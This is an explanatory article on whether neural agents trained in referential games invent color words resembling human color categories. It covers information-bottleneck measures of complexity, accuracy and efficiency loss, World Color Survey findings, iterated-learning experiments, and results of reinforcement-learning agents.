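# Color words invented by neural agents and their resemblance to human categories

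## How the efficiency of a naming system is measured

Emergent communication is a code that artificial agents develop when researchers train them on a shared task without teaching them a language. The agents start with meaningless symbols. Training rewards them when one agent's symbol helps another do its part of the task, and over many rounds the symbols become something like words. The experiments test whether agents trained to communicate well invent words with the same meanings as ours.

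Most of the careful comparisons with human language concern color, largely because the human data are good. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, chose color because they knew of no other domain with records both of how languages around the world name the same stimuli and of how made-up category systems change as people pass them on. Using these records requires measuring both how well a naming system does its job and how closely it resembles another. A system can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

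### The game and the color chips

In a referential game, a speaker sends a message about a target, and a listener must identify or reconstruct the target from the message. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, had the listener pick a color from a full palette and gave a higher reward the closer the pick was to the target. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, showed the listener only the target and a distractor, and a round succeeded if the listener chose the target. In both games the message is a single word. Each game produces a naming system, which is a mapping from colors to words that may be probabilistic.

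The palette in nearly all of this work comes from the World Color Survey (WCS), which recorded the names that speakers of 110 languages of nonindustrialized societies gave to 330 color chips. The chips form a chart with hue running across and lightness running down, and each chip has the highest saturation available for its hue and lightness. Researchers pool the answers of each language's speakers into one naming system. If seven speakers in ten use a word for a chip, that word gets probability 0.7 for that chip. The procedure for neural networks is much the same. Chaabouni and colleagues drew 25 words per chip from each trained speaker and counted them. Human and machine naming systems can then both be written as tables with a row for each chip and a column for each word, so the same formulas apply to both.

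To measure how similar two chips look, researchers convert each chip to a point in CIELAB, a three-dimensional color space designed so that distance approximates how different two colors look to people. The approximation holds best for colors that are close together. Distance on the chart is a poor guide to similarity because chips that form a regular grid there are spaced quite unevenly in CIELAB, with the yellows standing out from the rest.

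### Meaning, need, complexity and accuracy

*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) introduced the framework that almost every later study uses. The framework is based on the information bottleneck (IB), a general principle for compressing data while keeping the part that matters. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) presented the same framework as a game between two agents and proposed that it could guide how machines represent meaning.

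The speaker in this framework does not hold an exact color in mind. A meaning $m$ is a probability distribution over possible colors $u$, with most of its weight on the target and some on colors that look like it. For a chip $c$, the distribution is a Gaussian blob around that chip's position in CIELAB:

$$m_c(u) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u-c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Zaslavsky and colleagues set $\sigma^2 = 64$, so the blob's standard deviation is 8 CIELAB units, about the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart.

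Speakers have to communicate some colors more often than others, and the need distribution $p(m)$ records these frequencies. Nobody has measured it directly. Chaabouni and colleagues assumed in their main experiments that all chips are equally needed. Zaslavsky and colleagues instead inferred need from the naming data. For each language, they found the distribution over chips under which its words carry the most information about the chips, and then they averaged these distributions over languages. Because this method is somewhat circular, they also tested the model on languages they had left out of the average.

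The naming system is the probability $q(w|m)$ that the speaker uses word $w$ for meaning $m$. Its complexity is the mutual information between meanings and words,

$$I(M;W)=\sum_{m,w} p(m)\,q(w|m)\log_2\frac{q(w|m)}{q(w)}$$

where $q(w)$ is how often the word occurs overall. In plain terms, complexity is the number of bits that a word reveals, on average, about which meaning the speaker had. It is a different thing from the size of the vocabulary. A vocabulary of $k$ words caps complexity at $\log_2 k$ bits, but a system can sit far below the cap if it hardly uses some of the words or uses them interchangeably. A perfect synonym adds a word and no complexity at all.

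On the other side is the listener, who hears $w$ and forms a picture of what the speaker meant. The framework assumes an ideal listener, one who knows the speaker's habits and averages over all the meanings that could have led to the word:

$$\hat m_w(u)=\sum_m q(m|w)\,m(u)$$

Accuracy, which some papers call informativeness, is $I(W;U)$, the mutual information between words and the colors they refer to. Maximizing it brings the listener's distribution over colors as close as possible to the speaker's, because the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, zero when they coincide) equals $I(M;U)-I(W;U)$. The term $I(M;U)$ depends only on how blurred the meanings are, so it sets an upper limit on accuracy, whatever words are used.

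Researchers use the Gaussian meanings and the ideal listener to score neural agents. Chaabouni and colleagues trained their agents without either, and without any reference to complexity or accuracy, so a high score is a finding about such agents.

### Four chips on a ring

The definitions are easier to follow on a toy palette of four chips arranged in a ring, which is small enough to work out by hand. The speaker needs to refer to each chip equally often. Each meaning assigns probability 0.6 to its own chip, 0.2 to each of the two neighbors and 0 to the chip opposite.

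Before hearing a word, the listener considers four chips equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Suppose the language has two words, one for chips 1 and 2 and one for chips 3 and 4. Hearing the first word cuts the candidate meanings from four to two, so the complexity is 1 bit. The listener then averages those two meanings, which gives the four chips probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The uncertainty in that distribution, $-\sum p\log_2 p$, is 1.72 bits. The accuracy is the uncertainty the word removed, 2 − 1.72, or about 0.28 bit.

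If the two words instead cover opposite pairs, chips 1 and 3 against chips 2 and 4, complexity is still 1 bit. But after hearing the first word, the listener assigns the four chips probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. These are almost as even as they would be with no word at all, so accuracy falls to about 0.03 bit.

The two splits are equally complex, even though pairing opposite colors seems more complicated. As Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) explain in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, when each meaning always gets the same word, IB complexity depends only on how often each word occurs, not on the shape of the categories. A partition that groups similar colors and one that groups dissimilar colors are therefore equally complex if their words are equally frequent, and they differ only in accuracy.

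With four words, one per chip, complexity rises to 2 bits. The listener then recovers the speaker's meaning exactly, and accuracy reaches 0.63 bit, the maximum for this ring. This is well below 2 bits because the speaker was already unsure of the color.

### The trade-off and the frontier

More accuracy generally costs more complexity. The IB principle puts the two into one objective, which an efficient system makes as small as possible:

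$$\mathcal{F}_\beta = I(M;W)-\beta\, I(W;U)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth. When $\beta$ is low, complexity matters more than accuracy, and the best system has a single word for everything. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the best system has a separate word for each meaning. The following table gives the objective for the five systems on the ring, and the smallest value in each column marks the best system.

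| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | β = 2 | β = 3.1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all four chips | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, adjacent pairs | 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| Two words, opposite pairs | 1 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Four words, used loosely | 1 | 0.34 | 0.32 | **−0.06** | −0.36 |
| Four words, one per chip | 2 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.05 | **−0.52** |

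The adjacent split is never the best system, even though it is the obvious way to use two words. A speaker does better by using the four exact words half the time and a filler word that could mean any chip the other half. That uses 1 bit and yields half of 0.63, about 0.31 bit. The "loose" system in the table does better still, and is about the best possible on the ring with 1 bit. Its speaker gives a chip its own word 79 percent of the time, the word of each neighbor 10 percent of the time, and the word of the opposite chip 1 percent of the time.

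Loose usage sounds like a defect in a language, but in the IB framework it follows from the mathematics. Any system that minimizes the objective satisfies

$$q(w|m)\propto q(w)\exp\left(-\beta\, D[m\,\|\,\hat m_w]\right)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A word becomes less likely for a meaning as the listener's picture of that word drifts away from the meaning, and it does so gradually. Category edges turn sharp only as $\beta$ goes to infinity. The same holds for the real chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues computed the most accurate hard partitions of the WCS palette with 2 to 11 words and found that they, too, fall short of what soft systems of equal complexity reach.

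On a plot of accuracy against complexity, the efficiency frontier is the curve showing the highest accuracy any naming system can attain at each level of complexity. Zaslavsky and colleagues traced it for the WCS chips by starting at a very high $\beta$, where every chip has its own word, and lowering $\beta$ through 1,500 values, using each solution as the starting point for solving the equations at the next value. This procedure can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, so the published curve is an estimate, though nothing in the later work suggests it is far off.

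Both ends of the frontier are impractical as languages. A system with a single word for everything has zero complexity and zero accuracy, and no other system of zero complexity is more accurate, so it lies on the curve. It is optimal for any $\beta$ up to 1, because a word carries information about the color only through the speaker's meaning, so accuracy never exceeds complexity and the objective can't drop below zero. At the other end, a system with one word per color has the maximum accuracy. For the 330 chips, its complexity is about 8.4 bits if all chips are equally needed, and about 7.4 bits under the need distribution that Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated. Chaabouni and colleagues stress that the theory does not rank the points on the curve. Efficiency therefore doesn't explain why the human languages in the WCS all keep to a short stretch near the low end, so their level of complexity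 needs an explanation as well as their efficiency.

Accuracy also differs from success at a particular task, which Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) call utility in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*. Their example is a passenger who has two words for telling an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. If the only task is to keep the car straight, the best code has one word for the narrow range of acceptable angles and one for everything else. The most accurate code splits the full circle of angles into halves. Depending on where the split falls, the halves may be useless for keeping the car straight, but they could help with another task, such as turning left or right. Training on a game directly rewards utility, so how accurate the resulting code will be is an open question in each experiment.

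### Efficiency loss

Efficiency loss is how far a naming system falls short of the frontier. Imel and Zaslavsky write the IB version as

$$\varepsilon=\min_\beta \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\mathcal{F}_\beta[q]-\mathcal{F}^*_\beta\right)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^*_\beta$ is the lowest value of the objective that any system attains at that $\beta$. The minimum over $\beta$ is there because a language comes with no label stating which trade-off it aims for, so researchers grant it the trade-off that suits it best. Division by $\beta$ turns the result into bits of accuracy. Geometrically, $\varepsilon$ is the vertical gap between the system and the curve: the accuracy it misses compared with the best system of equal complexity. The ring shows this in numbers. At β = 3.1 the adjacent split scores 0.14 against a best value of about −0.06, and the difference divided by 3.1 is about 0.06 bit, which is also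 0.34 minus 0.28. For the opposite split the loss is about 0.31 bit.

In their 2018 paper, Zaslavsky and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each language slightly differently, by minimizing the difference before dividing. They also ran a version that forces the optimal system to be as complex as the language, and the average loss over human languages was the same to two decimal places.

Chaabouni and colleagues use a simpler score, the straight-line distance from the system's point on the plot to the nearest point on the curve. It usually ranks systems in about the same order as the vertical gap, but its values are smaller. The slope of the curve at any point is $1/\beta$, and where human color languages lie, $\beta$ is barely above 1, so the curve rises at nearly 45 degrees. The straight-line distance there is roughly seven tenths of the vertical gap. A loss of 0.1 may therefore represent different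 amounts of inefficiency in different papers.

The measured efficiency loss also depends on assumptions about perception. When Zaslavsky and colleagues raised the perceptual parameter $\sigma^2$ from 36 to 500, the average loss for the same human languages rose from 0.13 to 0.26 bit. Comparisons of efficiency losses are most informative within a single study, with the same meanings and need distribution.

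### Comparing two naming systems

Efficiency loss compares a system with a theoretical limit. To find out whether a machine's color words resemble those of English or any other language, researchers need to compare two systems with each other, and the usual tool is gNID, the generalized normalized information distance. Imagine that a speaker of each language names the same color, independently of the other. If the languages divide up colors alike, one speaker's word tells a lot about the other's. Zaslavsky and colleagues define

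$$\mathrm{gNID}(W_1,W_2)=1-\frac{I(W_1;W_2)}{\max\{I(W_1;W_1'),\,I(W_2;W_2')\}}$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the words from the two languages. $W_1'$ is the word that a second, independent speaker of the first language would give for the same color, and $W_2'$ is defined the same way for the second language. Two identical systems score 0, and two systems whose words carry no information about each other score 1. The score depends only on how the systems divide color space, so swapping the labels doesn't change it.

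The formula includes a second speaker because two speakers of the same language don't always use the same word for a color. An older measure, NID, divides by the entropy of the words. This works for hard partitions, and Imel and Zaslavsky still use 1 − NID to measure alignment. With soft categories, however, the NID between a language and itself can be positive. gNID avoids this problem by dividing by the agreement within a language instead. It can in principle be negative, although Zaslavsky and colleagues found no such case when they compared languages with optimal systems.

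On the ring, the adjacent split {1, 2} and {3, 4} has the same complexity, accuracy and efficiency loss as the split shifted by one chip, {2, 3} and {4, 1}. But knowing a chip's word in one language doesn't help predict its word in the other, so the gNID between them is 1, the same as between two unrelated codes. Real color space is less symmetrical than a ring, so experiments are needed to determine whether equally efficient systems can differ this much there.

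### Convexity

Some papers also look at the shape of the categories. A category is convex if anything lying between two of its members also belongs to it; in CIELAB, "between" means on the straight line joining two colors. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that color terms in all languages denote convex regions. Real data are noisy, so researchers measure a degree of convexity. Following earlier work by Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, Carlsson and colleagues take the convex hull of a category, the smallest convex region that contains all its chips, and compute what share of the chips inside the hull belong to the category:

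$$\mathrm{convexity}(w)=\frac{|w|}{|\mathrm{ConvHull}(w)|}$$

Suppose five chips lie in a row and a word covers the first, second and fifth. Its convex hull contains all five, so the word scores 3/5. A word for the remaining two chips scores 1. The system's score is the average over words, weighted by the number of chips in each, or 0.76 here. The measure needs hard categories, so Carlsson and colleagues first assign each chip to its most common word. The score therefore ignores any variation in how a chip is named.

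Convex systems are often efficient, because a listener who hears a word for a compact region has a good idea of the color. But Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out that neither property guarantees the other. The four chips give an extreme example if they are placed at the corners of a square. The hull of an opposite pair is then a diagonal that passes over no other chip, so both two-word systems are perfectly convex by the chip count, even though one has nearly ten times the accuracy of the other.

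## Color naming in human languages and human learners

Human languages are the benchmark for judging whether invented color words resemble human ones. Color naming varies a good deal across these languages, and researchers argued for decades over whether they share anything beyond giving similar colors the same name.

### Universals and their critics

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that every language draws its basic color terms from the same eleven categories, and that languages add these categories in a regular order. In their proposal, a language first separates dark from light, then adds red, then green and yellow, then blue, and later the rest.

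Berlin and Kay's evidence for universal color categories was thin. Kay and Regier (2003) acknowledged in *Resolving the question of color naming universals* that it came from 20 languages, 17 of them written languages of industrialized societies. For most languages, Berlin and Kay had tested a single speaker, who lived in the San Francisco Bay area and also knew English. Critics pointed to languages that did not fit the proposed universals. Most of these languages have one word for both green and blue. In Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, the boundaries between color words fall in different places than in English. Berinmo speakers are better at telling colors apart from memory when a Berinmo boundary runs between them, but not when an English boundary does. English speakers show the opposite pattern. Some relativists concluded that color categories are mostly convention, limited by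 little more than a rule that one word can't cover unconnected regions of color space.

The World Color Survey, with about 24 speakers per language, made a proper test possible. Kay and Regier reduced each term to its center point in CIELAB and added up the distances from each term to the nearest term in every other language. For comparison, they made 1,000 altered versions of the data by rotating each language's terms together around the hue circle by a random angle. This kept each language's internal layout but removed its alignment with the others. The real terms clustered more tightly than those in any altered version. Category boundaries and vocabulary size vary across languages, but the centers of the categories cluster in the same places, mostly near the colors that English speakers call red, green, blue and so on.

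### The rotation test

Clustering shows that languages group colors in similar ways, but it doesn't explain why. In 2007 Regier, Kay and Khetarpal proposed that color terms divide an unevenly shaped perceptual space well, grouping similar colors and separating dissimilar ones. To test this, they scored a real naming system on how well it did so, shifted all its labels the same number of columns along the hue axis of the chart, and scored it again.

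A rotated system has as many words as the original, and its categories have the same shapes on the chart. Rotation would do no harm if a good system only had to give neighboring chips the same word, and it makes no difference on the symmetrical ring of four chips. Real color space is lopsided, so rotation may move a boundary to a place where it splits a group of similar colors. The color systems of real languages generally scored best unrotated.

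The 2007 study tested no more than six categories. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, applied its criterion to eleven, the number common in industrialized societies, and got unsatisfactory results. Results for seven to ten categories were mixed. Jraissati and Douven suggest that other criteria begin to matter as color vocabularies grow.

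### How close human languages come to the frontier

Zaslavsky and colleagues replaced the 2007 criterion with the information bottleneck and scored human languages against the efficiency frontier. They added American English to the 110 WCS languages and excluded 15 languages that had too few responses for some chips, leaving 96. They scored each language with a need distribution estimated from other languages.

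The average efficiency loss was 0.18 bit, so human languages are close to the limit but not on it. Although the definition of efficiency does not require it, the languages also resemble optimal systems on the frontier. The average gNID between a language and the optimal system at its best-fitting β was 0.18.

Zaslavsky and colleagues used the rotation test to check whether any sensible naming system would score this well. They compared each language with 39 rotated variants, one for each possible shift along the 40 hue columns. In 93 percent of languages, the real system was more efficient than all of its variants. In the rest, it beat most of them, and the most efficient variant was only a small rotation away. The result does not depend on the need distribution, which came from the real systems and might have favored them. With all chips equally needed, 98 percent of languages were most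 efficient unrotated.

They also built 1,800 artificial systems with 3 to 20 words. Each word got a randomly chosen chip as its center and a random Gaussian blob around it, so these systems group similar colors but have no other connection to human language. The table gives average scores.

| Naming systems | Need distribution | Efficiency loss (bits) | gNID from optimal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
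| Human languages | Estimated from naming data | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Random Gaussian systems | Estimated from naming data | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Human languages | All chips equally needed | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Random Gaussian systems | All chips equally needed | 0.36 | 0.47 |

Human languages are more efficient on average under either need distribution, but their resemblance to the optimal systems depends more on which distribution is used. With equal need, the gNID for human languages more than doubles to 0.39, close to the 0.47 for the random systems. A third need distribution, based on how often colors appear on objects in photographs, gives human languages nearly the same scores as equal need. Much of the close match between human and optimal systems therefore comes from a need distribution that researchers inferred from how people name colors, although the estimate does carry over to languages left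 out of it.

Zaslavsky and colleagues also compared the IB account with an older one that measures complexity by the number of common color terms and predicts hard category boundaries. When they reduced each chip to its most common name, the two accounts matched the human data equally well. The IB account did much better on the full naming probabilities, with a gNID of 0.18 against 0.47. Its main advantage is explaining why boundaries are soft and why some regions have no agreed name.

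### A narrow range of β

The best-fitting β averaged 1.03, with a standard deviation of 0.01. English, one of the more complex systems in the data, had a β of about 1.085. The range is small, even though the languages have from 3 to 11 major color terms, because the frontier is nearly straight over this stretch. An extra bit of complexity gains about 0.97 bit of accuracy at β = 1.03 and 0.92 bit at β = 1.085, so a tiny change in β moves the optimum a long way along the curve.

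Zaslavsky and colleagues conclude that people value accuracy only slightly more than simplicity when they name colors, but this result depends on how blurred the speaker's meanings are. When they raised the perceptual parameter $\sigma^2$ from 64 to 500, a value earlier studies had used, the average weight on accuracy, β, rose to 1.77. Blurrier meanings make each bit of complexity yield less accuracy, so a language of the same complexity is optimal only at a higher β.

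As β grows from 1, the optimal system gains categories one after another. Each appears at a critical value of β, first as a rare word that isn't the most common name for any color, and then gradually takes over a region. Some real languages resemble stages of this process. Culina, spoken in Peru and Brazil, falls just after the point where green emerges. Its green word isn't the most common name for any chip, but it does appear in the naming probabilities. Agarabi, of Papua New Guinea, and Dyimini, of Ivory Coast, both have six major categories and lie close together on the curve. Blue is well established in Dyimini, while Agarabi speakers still disagree about it. The optimal systems show both the discrete stages that Berlin and Kay described and the gradual change that their critics described.

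### The yellow that comes too early

In the optimal information bottleneck (IB) solutions, yellow emerges first, followed by black, white and red, whereas real languages with few terms have black, white and red but no dominant yellow. Languages with three terms usually divide colors into light, dark and reddish.

Yellow probably gets its own term so early because of the color space. Yellow chips stick out from the rest in CIELAB, so naming them separately gains a lot of accuracy for little added complexity. Yellow also comes first when all chips are equally needed, which suggests that the estimated need distribution is not the cause. When Zaslavsky and colleagues switched to CIELUV, a related color space, red emerged much earlier, although the average scores hardly changed. They suggest that languages with few terms may be reasonably efficient without being optimal, since these languages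 all lie close to the curve. That is plausible, but it means that efficiency alone does not predict the human three-term system. An artificial agent that minimized the IB objective perfectly would divide colors differently from people at this level of complexity.

### Chains of human learners

Surveys record the naming systems that languages have ended up with. To study how these systems change, researchers use iterated learning, in which each generation learns a naming system from examples produced by the one before. As the system is passed on, people change the parts they find hard to learn or remember. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a long enough chain of idealized Bayesian learners produces each system in proportion to its probability under the learners' prior expectations, whatever system the chain started from. A chain can therefore reveal biases that are too weak to see in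 one person.

Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, ran transmission chains with people in Berkeley. The main experiment had 20 chains of 13 generations, each starting from a random assignment of made-up words to the 330 WCS chips. The languages had at most two, three, four, five or six words, with four chains for each limit. Each participant saw six examples of each word, which stayed on the screen, and then named every chip. The next participant's examples came from these answers. Participants did not have to communicate with each other and got no feedback.

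Xu and colleagues measured the distance between two systems by their variation of information:

$$\mathrm{VI}(C,C')=H(C)+H(C')-2I(C;C')$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the words in a system. VI is the uncertainty about a chip's word in one system given its word in the other, summed over both directions. The distance between the chains and the WCS languages fell quickly, and from the fourth generation on it was statistically indistinguishable from the average distance between WCS languages.

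Xu and colleagues also rotated the final systems along the hue axis, because any system that gives neighboring colors the same name would be closer to the WCS than a random one. The rotated systems matched the WCS significantly less well, which means that the original systems resembled human languages in where their hue boundaries fell as well as in grouping neighboring colors.

A harder problem is that all the participants spoke English. As a check, nine other English speakers sorted the chips using *black*, *white*, *red*, *green*, *yellow* and *blue*. Their systems resembled one another much more than they resembled the systems from the chains, so the chain participants weren't simply applying English under new labels. But the chains moved closer to English as they went on, and the check can't rule out a partial influence from English. Xu and colleagues say a proper control would need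 speakers of many languages.

*The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* reports that the three-term chains settled on dark, light and red, which is relevant to the yellow problem. English has words for both red and yellow, so knowing English does not obviously explain the choice of red over yellow. Human learners seem to have a preference for red that also appears in real languages but not in the IB model.

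### Does learning favor informative words or simple ones?

Researchers disagree about whether learning by itself makes languages good for communication. Carstensen, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Language evolution in the lab tends toward informative communication*, found that category systems passed from one learner to the next in the laboratory become more informative, even though nobody uses them to communicate. Carr, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Simplicity and informativeness in semantic category systems*, argued that learning favors simplicity and that the pressure to be informative comes from communication.

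These views are hard to tell apart in a chain that starts from a random system. Random systems are hard to learn and uninformative, and giving similar things the same name helps with both problems. Learners who favor only simplicity will therefore seem, for a while, to favor informativeness.

Carr and colleagues used stimuli for which simplicity and informativeness favor different categories: 64 circles that vary in size and in the angle of a line inside them, with eight values of each. A language with four words can divide the 8 × 8 grid into quadrants, such as small circles with low angles, or into strips that depend on angle alone. Strips follow a simpler rule, but quadrants are more compact. If a step in size counts as much as a step in angle, the average squared distance of a circle from the center of its category is 2.5 for quadrants and 5.5 for strips, so a listener learns more from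 a quadrant word. The result favors simplicity, since none of the 12 chains ended with quadrants. Eight ended with words that depended only on angle, two with words that depended only on size, and two with no meaningful distinctions.

Chains with larger vocabularies support the same conclusion. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) includes a reanalysis of an experiment in which Kirby, Cornish and Smith had people pass on names for 27 meanings. With learning alone, the number of distinct words fell from 27 to between two and five within ten generations. When the experimenters removed homonyms from what each participant saw, about 16 words remained, or 0.59 per meaning. Xu and colleagues limited their color chains to between two and six words from the start, so those chains may have begun near the vocabulary size at which such a collapse stops.

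Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, rescored the color chains and the circle chains with the IB measures. In both, efficiency loss tended to fall over the generations, and the systems grew more similar to their optimal counterparts. Most chains ended with neither one word for everything nor the most informative system their vocabulary allowed. In each experiment, all but two of the final systems were more efficient than each of 1,000 permuted versions of themselves.

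Imel and colleagues also interpret the circles differently. People sorting these stimuli tend to attend to one feature at a time, so they don't weigh size and angle equally when judging similarity. Words for angle alone lose little information for someone who hardly notices size. The model therefore gives angle a weight of 0.7 and size a weight of 0.3. Imel and colleagues chose these weights by searching for the values that made the chains look most efficient. They correctly point out that fixed weights can't produce a trend across generations, but the weights do affect how efficient an angle-only system ends up looking.

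The reanalysis is good evidence that chains of learners move toward efficient systems, but it doesn't settle the dispute over why. The permutation test is easier to pass than the rotation test because scrambling labels destroys any grouping of similar things, so a learner who wanted only simple categories would pass it too. IB complexity also doesn't measure the kind of simplicity at issue, since four equal strips and four equal quadrants both have a complexity of 2 bits. Imel and colleagues leave open whether people have a built-in bias toward informative words or whether the design of the experiments produced the result. They predict that adding communication would bring the chains closer to the frontier.

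### Vocabulary beyond color

Only the IB model's space of meanings is specific to color, so researchers can apply the model wherever they can estimate how similar things seem to people. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues, 2019) extended it to names for household containers and categories of animals. Later studies reported near-optimal compression in personal pronouns and in the grammatical marking of number, tense and evidentiality (the source of a speaker's claim).

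Other work finds a similar trade-off using different measures of simplicity. Carlsson and colleagues list kinship terms, numerals and names for seasons among the domains with evidence for it. Denić, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik found the same trade-off in indefinite pronouns such as *someone* and *anyone*, which shows that it isn't confined to words for things in the world. These results make it less likely that efficiency is a quirk of color vision. They can't be combined into a single measurement, because a kinship system that is near-optimal by one definition of complexity might not be by another.

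### Does near-optimal mean optimized?

A color-naming system can be efficient without having been optimized for efficiency. The anthropologist Stephen Levinson raised this problem in 2012 when he asked by what process languages become efficient. The learning chains show that a plausible process can move systems toward efficiency. In 2022 Zaslavsky and colleagues reported, from historical data, that one language's color naming had stayed efficient as it changed over time. Both findings support a pressure toward efficient systems, but neither shows that the pressure comes from communication.

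Another objection is that a color space built from human judgments might already contain linguistic categories, if the words people know affect how similar colors look to them. The evidence that human naming is efficient would then be partly circular. Zaslavsky and colleagues reply that a single space accounts for languages with very different color boundaries, which would be surprising if English or another language had strongly distorted it. They also cite evidence that infants too young to talk make color distinctions resembling common patterns in the WCS.

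The naming data are also open to doubt. WCS fieldworkers encouraged people to give short, common names, and did so more in some languages than in others. Zaslavsky and colleagues checked the effect on English by comparing unrestricted answers with answers cut down to the major terms, and found that complexity and accuracy barely changed.

Jraissati and Douven (2018) point out in *Delving Deeper Into Color Space* that color-naming studies have mostly used highly saturated color chips. These studies therefore provide little evidence about how languages divide the grays, beiges and dull browns inside the color solid. Data covering the full range give different results. In *Colour in Translation*, speakers of American English needed 47 color names to divide a perceptually uniform space and speakers of Himba needed 7. The human benchmark thus covers the naming of vivid colors, and a neural agent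 that matches it might still name duller colors differently from people.

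## Two neural agents inventing color words to win a game

Participants in color-naming experiments have human eyes and already speak a language, but artificial neural networks start with random weights. An experimenter can choose what input the networks receive, what they are rewarded for and how they exchange messages, then change one of these and rerun the experiment. Two studies, published eight months apart, used this control to test whether a pair of networks would develop efficient color words when trained only to succeed at a game.

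### Finding a color from its name

Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, made the listener work from the word alone. The speaker receives one of the 330 chips of the World Color Survey as three CIELAB coordinates, with random noise added to each. A small network with one hidden layer of 20 units turns the coordinates into a probability for each of 50 words. The listener, a network with a hidden layer of the same size, takes the message and assigns a probability to every chip on the palette, then draws its guess from those probabilities. The reward depends on how far the guess $\hat c$ lies from the target $c$:

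$$r = \exp\left(-0.001\,\lVert c-\hat c\rVert^2\right)$$

A perfect guess earns a reward of 1. A guess 8 CIELAB units away, a difference people can easily see, still earns 0.94. The reward drops to half at 26 units and to 0.08 at 50.

The noise on the coordinates represents how real objects vary in color, as a tree does over a year. Kågebäck and colleagues set its variance at ten levels from 1 to 512 and trained 25 pairs of agents at each. The game doesn't fix how many of the 50 words the agents use, but noise strongly affected the number. Noisier colors led to fewer words, although a little noise made vocabularies larger. Noise on the message also reduced the number of words, sharply at first and then more gradually. Kågebäck and colleagues compare noise to the complexity penalty in the IB objective, which also shrinks the vocabulary.

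### Learning by trial and error

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how each weight should change to reduce the error. The method needs every step from the weights to the outcome to be smooth, so that a tiny change in a weight makes a tiny change in the outcome. Choosing a word breaks the chain, because the speaker either sends a given word or doesn't. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, gets around the break by trial and error:

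1. The speaker draws a word from its probabilities for the chip.
2. The listener guesses, and the guess earns a reward $r$.
3. The training program compares $r$ with $b$, a running average of past rewards.
4. If $r$ is above $b$, the program adjusts the speaker's weights to make that word more likely for that color. If $r$ is below $b$, it makes the word less likely.

In symbols, each round moves the speaker's weights $\theta$ in the direction

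$$(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(w|c)$$

Suppose the running average is 0.5. A guess 20 units from the target earns 0.67, so the word gets an upward push of 0.17. A guess 40 units away earns 0.20, so the word gets a downward push of 0.30. The agents can't tell from a single round which word would have been better, so they need a great many rounds. Each agent is also learning to work with a partner that keeps changing, which makes it harder to settle on a shared code.

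Kågebäck and colleagues found this so slow that they trained most of their agents differently. In the faster version, the speaker sends its whole list of 50 probabilities, with noise added to every entry. Because this message can vary smoothly, adjustments can pass back from the listener to the speaker. The noise gradually pushes the speaker to put nearly all the probability on one word for each color, since such messages are the easiest to tell apart after noise is added. After training, the researchers kept only the most probable word for each chip. The two methods produced fairly similar systems, and neither was clearly closer to human languages.

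### Efficient words with different boundaries

Kågebäck and colleagues scored the finished systems by how surprised a listener would be, on average, to learn which chip the speaker meant. For a chip $c$ and a word $w$, the surprise is $-\log_2 p(c|w)$, or about 5 bits if the word leaves 33 equally likely chips. The agents' systems produced about as much surprise as human languages with the same number of words. They also did nearly as well as possible on the 2007 criterion of grouping similar colors and separating dissimilar ones.

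The study's lower baseline was easy to beat because it assigned chips to words at random, ignoring the similarity between colors. Kågebäck and colleagues left the much harder rotation test to later work.

They also compared how the systems group individual chips, using the adjusted Rand index. It measures how often, across all pairs of chips, two naming systems agree on whether the pair shares a word. After a correction for chance, identical systems score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The table gives average scores for some vocabulary sizes. The last column compares human languages with a computer clustering of the chips by CIELAB similarity, which involves no communication.

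| Words | Human with human | Agent with agent | Human with agent | Human with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

With seven words, the agents' color systems resemble one another at least as much as human languages do, but they score only 0.29 when compared with human systems. Because the agents agree so well among themselves, they seem to have settled on a different way of dividing the colors, not a noisier version of the human one. At every vocabulary size from 3 to 11, simply clustering the chips by similarity produced categories closer to those of human languages than the game did.

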